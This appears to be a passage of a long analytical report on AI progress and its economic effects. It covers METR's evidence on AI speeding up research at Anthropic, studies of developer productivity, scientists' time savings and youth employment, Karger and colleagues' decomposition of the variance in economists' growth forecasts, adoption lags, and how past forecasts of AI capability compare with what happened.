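Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. He is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is, and thinks it "could go either way". That seems the right reading of the evidence. AI very probably speeds up research at Anthropic already, but the speedup could be modest or very large, and it is hard to tell early on whether a feedback loop will take off or fade.

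### What would favor each side

The pace of progress in 2027 is the most obvious thing to watch, and even a constant pace would be informative. Cotra points out that progress can stay at twice its old rate only if AI's uplift keeps growing, because the remaining ideas are harder. If progress rises to three or four times the old rate while computing power grows no faster than before, the intelligence explosion Kokotajlo expects becomes much more likely. If progress stays at twice the old rate while researchers' uplift grows from 10x to 30x, something other than labor is holding research back, as Erdil expects. A return towards the old rate would suggest that much of the 2026 acceleration was a one-time gain.

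Any such comparison needs harder tests, since METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Data from a second company would also help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes an internal capabilities index alongside its figures on agents and experiments. If OpenAI's agents take over far more of the work but the index doesn't rise any faster, their labor isn't speeding up progress. A similar acceleration at OpenAI would make it much less likely that METR's result came from a quirk in Anthropic's scores.

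Progress on the tasks that agents do worst would be more informative than a higher average. If their success rate at writing the code that runs OpenAI's models rises from 25% towards the 79% they achieve at monitoring, fewer steps will be left to slow down the rest. Progress on the most important parts of training a model would be informative for the same reason. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to those parts on its own, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there. If AI still can't make such contributions at the end of 2027, the skeptics will have a much stronger case.

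## What AI has changed at work so far

METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns people who build AI. Researchers have measured how much other workers use AI, how much more they produce with it, and whether employers then need fewer of them. The effects become smaller and less certain from the first of these measures to the last.

### Many users, few hours

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed American adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. But workers used AI in only 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% around the third quarter of 2024. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the FRED Blog, takes these figures from a nationally representative online survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. Respondents could answer in ranges, so 6.3% is the midpoint between a lower and an upper estimate.

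The survey also asks AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The reported savings equal 2.2% of all work hours, up from 1.6% in late 2024. If AI users work as many hours as everyone else, a user with a 40-hour week spends about 6.4 hours working with AI and saves about 2.2 hours. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, though, as METR's first study of developers showed.

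Surveys of firms give lower figures than surveys of people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work (presumably including some who don't use it every week). Both figures can be right because most firms are small, so a survey that counts every firm once gives little weight to the large employers where many people work. Employees can also use a chatbot even if their firm hasn't adopted one.

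Most of this use is also occasional. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. On more than 40% of job tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but usage reaches half on fewer than 3% of tasks.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than any of these shares. At the recent pace of AI progress, the AI Futures Project's relationship between revenue and benchmark scores implies that the leading company's revenue grows nearly ninefold a year. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, but it can rise sharply because a few of them use it far more heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose monthly spending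 per developer on one AI coding tool rose from $42 in July 2025, when the tool was new there, to $856 in April 2026. Spending rose twentyfold, while the number of code changes each developer submitted rose only 1.7-fold.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company in that study asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can check before it becomes part of the product. He and colleagues collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

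Other things besides AI changed in that time, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusted for how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew 1.5-fold and the colleagues' 1.1-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36x.

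The main estimate of AI's effect on output at the company is 1.46x. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. The remainder of the doubling in output came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better models or something unrelated to AI may have caused it, so He and colleagues conclude only that AI's full effect lies between about 1.5x and 2.09x. The lower end is also uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

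Gains varied widely around the average. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may find more uses for AI, so a light user wouldn't necessarily triple their output by using it more. Developers also gained more on newer code, with gains of 44% in projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones. The 12% estimate is too imprecise to rule out no gain.

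Developers don't seem to have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The bigger reason for caution is that the company was unusually well suited to AI, with enthusiastic managers and no limit on what developers could spend on it. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

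Code reviewers couldn't keep up. Pull requests across the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by using AI to review code as well as write it.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |

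Even so, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence about slow damage, because somebody has to notice a problem before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. The measure also misses code that works today but nobody at the company understands well enough to repair next year.

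*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### How 180% more coding became 30% more releases

More work is needed to turn a pull request into a product that anyone can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Using a past comparison group avoids the common problem that today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

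The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on a task. The table shows how much each kind of output rose. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The middle column comes from a formula explained below.

| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | All three generations, measured |
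|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link" model. Each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing or deciding what to ship. More of one is a poor substitute for the other. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. If human effort stays constant and 1 stands for the level before AI, their estimates imply roughly that

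output of a stage = (0.75 ÷ input³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where the input is the output of the stage before. Doubling the input raises a stage's output by 43%, and even an unlimited input raises it by only 59%. Starting from 228% more lines of code and applying the formula five times gives the middle column.

The fit is good, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, so it isn't a strict test. AI agents also write wordy code, which inflates the count of lines without adding anything useful. That may explain some of the early drop, but it can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

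The 30% figure could probably go higher. Agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code, apparently because they also do some of the later steps. If they learn to test and review reliably, more of the extra code should reach users.

The two studies are fairly consistent. He and colleagues measured output only as far as pull requests, a stage where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. If the formula held at the company with the target, doubling pull requests would increase releases by only about 25%.

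The two research teams disagree more about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because output among the first people to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply after a better model came out in November 2025. The other team, He and colleagues, found that AI users gained no more than non-users after each new model, and that gains rose with accumulated use instead. But by early 2026 only 36 developers at the company they studied were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Their method also can't detect an improvement that reaches everyone at once. Demirer and colleagues' GitHub evidence therefore seems somewhat stronger on this point, though practice may well matter too.

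The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from 2023 to mid-2026. But each month's new releases didn't get more ratings or downloads in total during their first three months, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the additional apps aren't very good or people don't have time to discover them. They also couldn't observe the software that companies write for their own use, where AI's benefits might be larger.

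In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to make programming teams smaller and move people to the later stages where work piles up. If firms follow this advice, AI could change who does what in a software company well before it changes how many people work there.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists report saving about three times as much time with AI as the average American worker who uses it. For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, compared with the 2.2 hours calculated above for American workers who use AI. The scientists put most of the time back into research.

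The estimate of seven hours saved may be too high. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. It is also unclear how much of the saved time scientists lose to checking AI's work. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it has just over five hours left.

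The American survey of work hours suggests that scientists use AI more than most people, but its estimates for scientists are imprecise. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick and colleagues, reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in science occupations was 6.1% in the fourth quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. Swings this large probably reflect the small number of scientists in the sample.

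The extra time hasn't removed the slowest parts of research. About 44% of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This fits with how scientists use AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of it for science.

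A backlog of hypotheses can still be useful. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a year and AI raises its supply of hypotheses from 12 to 100. The laboratory still runs ten experiments, but more of them may succeed if AI also helps pick the ten most promising. The benefit would be better results per experiment, which neither survey measured.

How long the bottleneck lasts probably depends on the field. A mathematician can have a computer check a proof, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built automated laboratories that exist only in software, told Hall that extending them to the real world is hard. So far, machines can run some chemistry experiments and little else, and work with animals is much harder to automate. A software company can try to clear its backlog by buying more AI, but a biology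 laboratory also needs equipment, staff and time for the cells to grow.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known sign of job losses comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In 2025 they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since generative AI became widespread, according to Karger and colleagues. Tawil reports that the fall was 16% in a version from that November, with no similar change for older workers or in less exposed occupations.

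A relative decline can be larger than the actual decline. If the number of young people in less exposed jobs grows from 100,000 to 106,000 while the number in exposed jobs falls from 100,000 to 92,000, the relative decline is 13% but the actual decline is 8%. The comparison is useful because a general recession would hurt both groups. But it can't rule out other causes that happen to hit beginners in exposed occupations. For example, software companies might have cut junior hiring because they had hired too many people a few years earlier.

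Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for this kind of alternative explanation in Denmark. They found a similar fall among young workers, but it wasn't linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If firms were replacing beginners with AI, we would expect a larger fall at firms that use it. This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline.

This evidence isn't conclusive, for two reasons. First, adoption is a crude measure of use. At the company in He and colleagues' study, light users gained nothing while heavy users tripled their output, so a study that puts both in the same category could miss an effect among heavy users. Second, jobs may be lost at a different firm from the one using AI. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 20% of respondents said that AI now did at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.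 If a bank stops paying a small design agency because its own staff use AI, the agency loses the jobs, but the bank counts as the adopter.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues examined the mix of occupations in the United States and found it broadly stable. That is good evidence against large-scale displacement, but employment could still have fallen for a small group. If young people in the most exposed occupations were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would remove about one job in 400, which would be hard to see in the national mix.

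Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has lagged behind other sectors since late 2022, but wages there haven't fallen. The timing fits the release of ChatGPT, but American interest rates had also risen steeply that year, and higher rates hurt some sectors more than others.

Average wages can hold steady or rise even when employers want fewer workers, because losing the lowest earners raises the average. A team with five senior staff on $100,000 and five juniors on $50,000 has an average salary of $75,000. If two juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to about $81,000 without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found rising wages alongside falling employment in AI-exposed jobs, and Karger and colleagues consider this consistent with firms relying on fewer, more experienced workers.

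All four studies date from March 2026 or earlier, so they mostly describe a labor market in which few people used AI agents. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code changes written by AI rose fastest after November 2025. If agents reduce hiring where chatbots didn't, these studies came too early to detect it.

### Call centers

It is also unclear how much AI has reduced employment in customer service. Global call center employment has fallen 5.3% since its 2023 peak, but this is a single total with no comparison group, so it can't be used to separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand or customers' new preference for apps.

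A study like the Danish one would help, but it would have to follow contracts between firms. When an American retailer installs a chatbot, the people who lose work may be employees of a contractor in Manila. The retailer might instead close its own call center, let AI handle the simple questions and send the difficult ones abroad, which would add jobs in the Philippines. He and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI helped less experienced customer support workers most. If that still holds, AI could make it easier for outsourcing firms to take on new staff and compete for harder work. The Philippine industry's continued growth is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't replacing call center workers elsewhere.

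### What hasn't reached the national statistics

There is strong evidence that many people use AI at work for a small part of their week and that programmers who use it heavily produce more code, but how much more is uncertain. There is also fairly good evidence that employment has fallen among young people in occupations exposed to AI, since the decline appears in two countries, but economists dispute whether AI caused it. No large change has appeared in the overall mix of American jobs.

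Productivity is also in dispute, and Tawil reports that Brynjolfsson and another economist, Jason Furman, think AI has begun to affect the national figures, while others disagree. In the survey of work hours, the share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in about a year and a half. If people had turned all of that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Quarterly growth often moves by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI, which may be why the dispute is hard to settle.

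The true contribution could be smaller, because people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on work that nobody uses, like many of the new iPhone apps. It could also be larger, because the survey covers only time that workers notice saving, and so misses work that AI does without any employee, such as answering customers. Even 0.4 points would be at the low end of the OECD's estimate of AI's effect in highly exposed countries over a decade, which Karger and colleagues give as 0.4 to 1.3 points a year. It would be several times the 0.07 or so points a year that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects on a related measure of productivity.

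## Whether workplace forecasts depend on the AGI date

Almost all the workplace effects researchers have measured so far come from AI well short of AGI. The case for forecasting deployment first assumes this will still be true in a few years, so people can plan for 2030 without settling when AGI will arrive. If the assumption is right, people who expect very different AI progress should still make similar forecasts about work and growth.

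### The view that forecasters disagree about AI

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compared 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth, which ranged from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points a year. Cunningham, an economist, attributed the spread mainly to different expectations of AI progress, rather than to disagreement about how much AI affects the economy today, how quickly it will spread, or how easily its services can replace those of people. If Cunningham is right, a useful economic forecast requires first taking a view on AI timelines.

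The most extreme forecasts fit this explanation well. Cunningham (2025) points out in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that two well-known low forecasts, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, effectively assume that AI won't improve. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18% a year in a scenario where AI can do all work within 20 years. The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, in which full automation arrives in 2034.

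But some large differences between forecasts don't depend on future AI. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those worth automating and by the savings on each. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula but read the evidence on each number differently, and their median estimate of 0.68 points a year is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a similar dispute between Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, and the OECD, whose estimates barely reach 0.5. Both accept that AI does useful work, but the OECD's economists expect licensing, liability rules and inertia to hold back its use.

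Models' forecasts can also differ more than those of the people who build them. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he didn't personally expect growth to average 30% over the next ten years, partly because his own timelines were longer than the model's.

Combined forecasts are also hard to interpret because they can hide what individual forecasters expect. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected rapid AI progress but fairly flat economic statistics. They may have thought that powerful AI would change the economy little, but Cunningham notes that uncertainty and disagreement could produce the same result. If some forecasters expect AI to replace office workers in the 2030s and others expect this in the 2060s, their combined forecast of employment falls slowly and smoothly, even though none of them expects that. Asking the same people about AI and about the economy separately avoids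 this problem.

### What Karger and colleagues asked

Karger and colleagues did this in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and few experts were willing to spend that long, so the researchers ended up with 121 of the 4,866 they contacted. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for experience and location.

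Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the best match for AI at the end of 2030. The table shows a few examples from each scenario, with the economists' average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI finishes years of research in months or days |
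| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than any freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as quickly as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual growth if it happens | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The rapid scenario is at least close to AGI, and it is more demanding in one way because it includes physical work.

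Respondents forecast each outcome overall and for each scenario. For the main outcomes, they gave 10th and 90th percentiles as well as a best guess, but only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario.

The economists' overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%, even though they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. In their written explanations, they most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips.

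### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how spread out the possible values of a number are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, or the standard deviation squared. Karger and colleagues merged all the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 into one distribution with a standard deviation of 1.494 points, and so a variance of 2.23. They then applied the law of total variance:

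Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

Here Y is growth, S is the scenario and E means the average. The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew which scenario will happen. The second term measures how far apart the scenarios' average growth rates are, which is the variance that knowing the scenario would remove.

Each term then splits in two again, since one economist can be unsure about a number and several economists can disagree about it.

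| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from uncertainty that individual economists report in their own forecasts. Contrary to Cunningham's conclusion, disagreement among economists about how a given level of AI would affect growth is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which level to expect.

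The method doesn't guarantee this result. In the researchers' invented example, one forecaster gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of around 2% otherwise and are fairly sure of their numbers. The scenarios then account for 89% of the variance.

### Why the scenarios matter so little to economists

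The variance between two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is p × (1 − p) × gap², where the gap is the difference between the outcomes. The economists gave rapid AI a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth, so the variance is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. This is about 5% of the total variance of 2.23, which matches the last two rows of the table.

The share may be so small only because these economists thought rapid AI progress unlikely. They answered before most of the progress of 2026, and many people would now give it a higher probability. But raising the probability to 50% also raises the average variance within scenarios, because economists are less sure about growth if AI progress is rapid. The standard deviation is 1.98 points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 in the other two combined.

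| | Rapid AI has a 14% chance | Rapid AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between scenarios | 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25 |
| Variance within scenarios | 0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 1.36² = 2.14 | 0.5 × 1.98² + 0.5 × 1.36² = 2.89 |
| Total | 2.26 | 3.14 |
| Share due to scenarios | 5% | 8% |

(The first total is slightly above the published 2.23 because the inputs are rounded.) Even at 50%, learning which scenario will happen would remove only 8% of the variance.

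The one-point gap matters far more, because it is squared in the formula. At a 50% probability, the scenarios would account for half of the variance if rapid AI added about 3.4 points to growth. Someone who expects rapid AI to bring the 18% growth of Korinek and Suh's scenario would attribute nearly all of the variance to the scenarios. So whether AI timelines matter to a growth forecast is partly an economic question, and Cunningham and Karger et al. can both be right about the forecasts they examined. Cunningham's collection includes models in which AI automates everything and growth explodes, while hardly any of the 69 economists seem to expect such an explosion by 2030.

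By a similar calculation, the 0.3% corresponds to economists' probabilities for rapid AI typically differing from the average by about eight percentage points. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 22% chance instead of 14% will forecast only 0.08 points more growth.

This sample captured little of the wider disagreement about AI, since three quarters of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 20% or less. Suppose half of a panel put it at 10% and the other half at 90%, roughly as skeptics and the AI Futures Project might. If everyone kept the economists' views on growth, disagreement about which scenario will happen would rise to about 5% of the variance, and disagreement about AI's effects would make up about 19%. Disagreement about effects would then be less than four times as large as disagreement about scenarios, down from about 50 times,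 so the case for ignoring AI timelines would be much weaker.

A factor that explains little of the variance can still have a large effect. Five years of growth at 3.3% instead of 2.0% would make the economy about 6.5% larger, so a finance ministry would want to know which scenario it was in. The scenarios explain little of the variance because the economists are so unsure about other influences on growth, such as recessions, trade and immigration.

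### How far to trust the result

Karger and colleagues caution that their calculation may count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Their scenarios combine abilities that may not arrive together, such as programming and housework, so two economists considering the rapid scenario may imagine different AI capabilities. One might also expect AI to go far beyond the rapid description, while another expects it to barely qualify. The researchers think the effect was limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

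The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the researchers hadn't asked for percentiles in those two. Economists disagreed most about which of these two was more likely. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. If their probabilities typically differ by 30 points and moderate progress adds 0.6 points of growth, the variance is (0.3 × 0.6)², or about 0.03. Counting it would move roughly 1.5% of the total variance from disagreement about economic effects to disagreement about AI progress. Disagreement about effects would still be about eight times as large as disagreement about progress.

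The researchers calculated each person's forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios from their overall and rapid ones, and discarded answers that gave a negative variance, which is impossible. They put the share of such answers among economists at 11% to 21%, although their detailed results show only 7% for growth up to 2030. These contradictions can arise when someone gives rapid AI a substantial chance but states a narrow overall range. The discarded answers may therefore have come from people for whom the scenarios should have mattered more than average. The effect is probably small at 7%, but the share was 22% among AI experts and 38% among the public.

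The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question. Someone looking at a chart where growth has stayed around 2% to 3% for decades will hesitate to enter 10%. This hesitation would shrink the gap between forecasts for the different scenarios, so the scenarios would explain less of the variance.

The growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If AI reached the rapid level only during 2030, its final and most important improvements would come too late to affect that average. Given this timing, an extra percentage point of growth is quite a lot.

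The survey's results for 2050 can't show how much a forecast for that year depends on the date of AGI either. The scenarios again account for about 5% of the variance in growth, but they still describe AI in 2030. A world with slow progress until 2030 might get AGI in 2035 or never, so all disagreement about AGI dates after 2030 counts as disagreement within a scenario.

Comparing groups of economists is a rougher test that doesn't need the variance calculation. LEAP asked a shortened version of the same questions in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in Karger and colleagues' sample. The median growth forecast was 2.5% in both samples. Within Karger and colleagues' sample, economists who gave rapid progress an above-median chance forecast growth of 2.6%, against 2.2% for the rest. These groups had only 29 and 37 members, and their answers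 overlapped heavily. The difference between their forecasts is also larger than the one-point gap can easily explain, so economists who are optimistic about AI may also be optimistic about growth for other reasons.

The evidence suggests that economists' growth forecasts up to about 2030 depend only a little on how fast they expect AI to progress. That could be because they understand how slowly economies change, or because they haven't thought through what the rapid scenario would mean, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

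### Forecasts that do move with AI progress

Forecasts of how much people will use AI at work depend much more on AI progress. Karger and colleagues also asked about the outcomes in the table below, which gives the economists' median forecasts for 2030.

| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
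| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Adults in the labor force | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

AI-assisted hours and AI's electricity use are both roughly three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. If the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 50%, and the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, the weighted average forecast for AI-assisted hours would rise from 12.6% to about 17.5%, a relative increase of almost 40%. The same change would raise the growth forecast from 2.5% to 2.8%.

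A company that sells AI software, or a utility planning power stations for data centers, therefore has to make AI progress a central part of its forecast, even over four years. It would still have to account for economists' disagreement about adoption. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their estimates for the share of work hours assisted by AI ranges from 13% to 40%.

The employment figures look steadier, but the 2.2-point difference in labor force participation between slow and rapid progress is about 6 million people, given a US population of about 270 million aged 16 and over. Most of this difference doesn't show up in the unemployment rate because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

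The economists' expectations about which occupations will grow seem to depend much less on the pace of AI. Each respondent ranked 10 of 43 occupation groups by how they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030. Economists were most optimistic about health professionals, the armed forces, and personal care and service workers. They were most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Assuming rapid progress made them somewhat more pessimistic about most occupations, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. Someone choosing between training as a nurse or a clerk could use that ranking without an opinion about AGI. A government deciding how many retraining places to pay for would need to know how many clerks will lose their jobs, which the ranking doesn't include.

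The same economists thus expect better AI to increase use a lot within a few years, but growth only a little. Both expectations can be right if people start using a new capability quickly but their use takes longer to raise output. Forecasts of use would then depend on new AI at shorter horizons than forecasts of productivity.

### The lag between capability and use

If workplaces take five years to start using new AI capabilities, work in 2030 will reflect the AI of 2025, which anyone can already examine, but if they take only one year, it will reflect the AI of 2029, which forecasters disagree widely about.

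AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2026, so its date can't affect a workplace forecast whose horizon is no longer than the lag (leaving aside people who act in advance, discussed below). Once the horizon exceeds the lag by about a year, anyone who takes short timelines seriously can no longer treat the forecast as independent of the AGI date. The AI Futures Project thinks AGI could well arrive by the end of 2027, while most of LEAP's experts expect a much longer wait. A forecast of work at the end of 2030, four years away, doesn't depend on the AGI date if the lag is four years or more. If the lag is three years, the forecast depends on AI at the end of 2027, and it matters a great deal which group is right.

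People with longer timelines can forecast further ahead before the AGI date matters. The invented forecaster from the beginning has a median of 2035. With a three-year lag, AGI would have to arrive by the end of 2027 to reach the workplace by the end of 2030. The forecaster gives that a 4% chance and could reasonably leave it out of most plans. With a one-year lag, the chance is 21%, which is too high to leave out.

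A single lag is a simplification because some firms adopt a technology years before others. Shenk gives 40 years for the integration of electricity and 20 for computers. The next table shows how much work AGI would have changed by the end of 2030, assuming it changes the same amount each year until it has changed all work.

| Time to reach all work | AGI arrives at the end of 2027 | AGI arrives at the end of 2029 |
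|---|---|---|
| 40 years, like electricity | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 years, like computers | 15% | 5% |
| 10 years | 30% | 10% |
| 5 years | 60% | 20% |

Technologies usually spread slowly at first, so the true figures for the early years would probably be lower. But even 15% of American work equals the work of about 25 million people. A national forecast therefore still depends on the AGI date even if average diffusion is slow, though the dependence is smaller and concentrated in the firms that adopt first.

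Two decisions in the same industry can differ in whether they depend on the AGI date. Suppose a bank is hiring an outside call center at the end of 2026 and knows from experience that connecting a new AI system to its customer records takes a year. If the contract ends in December 2027, only AI that already exists at signing could replace the call center before then, so the bank can ignore AGI forecasts. If the contract runs until the end of 2031, the bank could be using any AI released by the end of 2030 before the contract ends. It should then care whether AGI has a 5% or a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and might pay extra for the right to cancel early.

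AGI can affect the workplace before it exists, because people act on what they expect. A law firm that expects AGI in 2028 might stop recruiting trainees in 2027. Forecasts of hiring and investment can therefore depend on AGI dates, or at least on employers' and investors' beliefs about them, even if AI spreads slowly. Financial markets showed little sign of this as of October 2025. Cunningham cites an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, and notes that rates hadn't risen. Either investors didn't expect transformative AI soon or they hadn't acted on that belief.

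The lag might also depend on when AGI arrives, since Shenk suggests that AI may help with its own adoption by automating compliance work and regulatory approvals. Suppose a hospital needs six years to adopt the AI of 2026, but would need only two to adopt AGI because AGI could do most of the testing and paperwork. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the hospital would be using it by the end of 2029, three years before it would have finished adopting the AI of 2026. A forecaster who assumed a six-year lag for AGI too would expect the hospital to adopt it at the end of 2033.

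## Which forecasts have been accurate so far

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes without it. But many of the same forecasters have made predictions about the next year or two, and some of those can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would be by 2026, in one case by decades. They underestimated AI companies' revenue too, but were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

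### Scores on tests

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with the forecasts of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He had predicted for LEAP that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

LEAP's own data confirm that most of the panel did worse than Todd. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of at least 90% for 2030, and AI passed 90% about four years before then.

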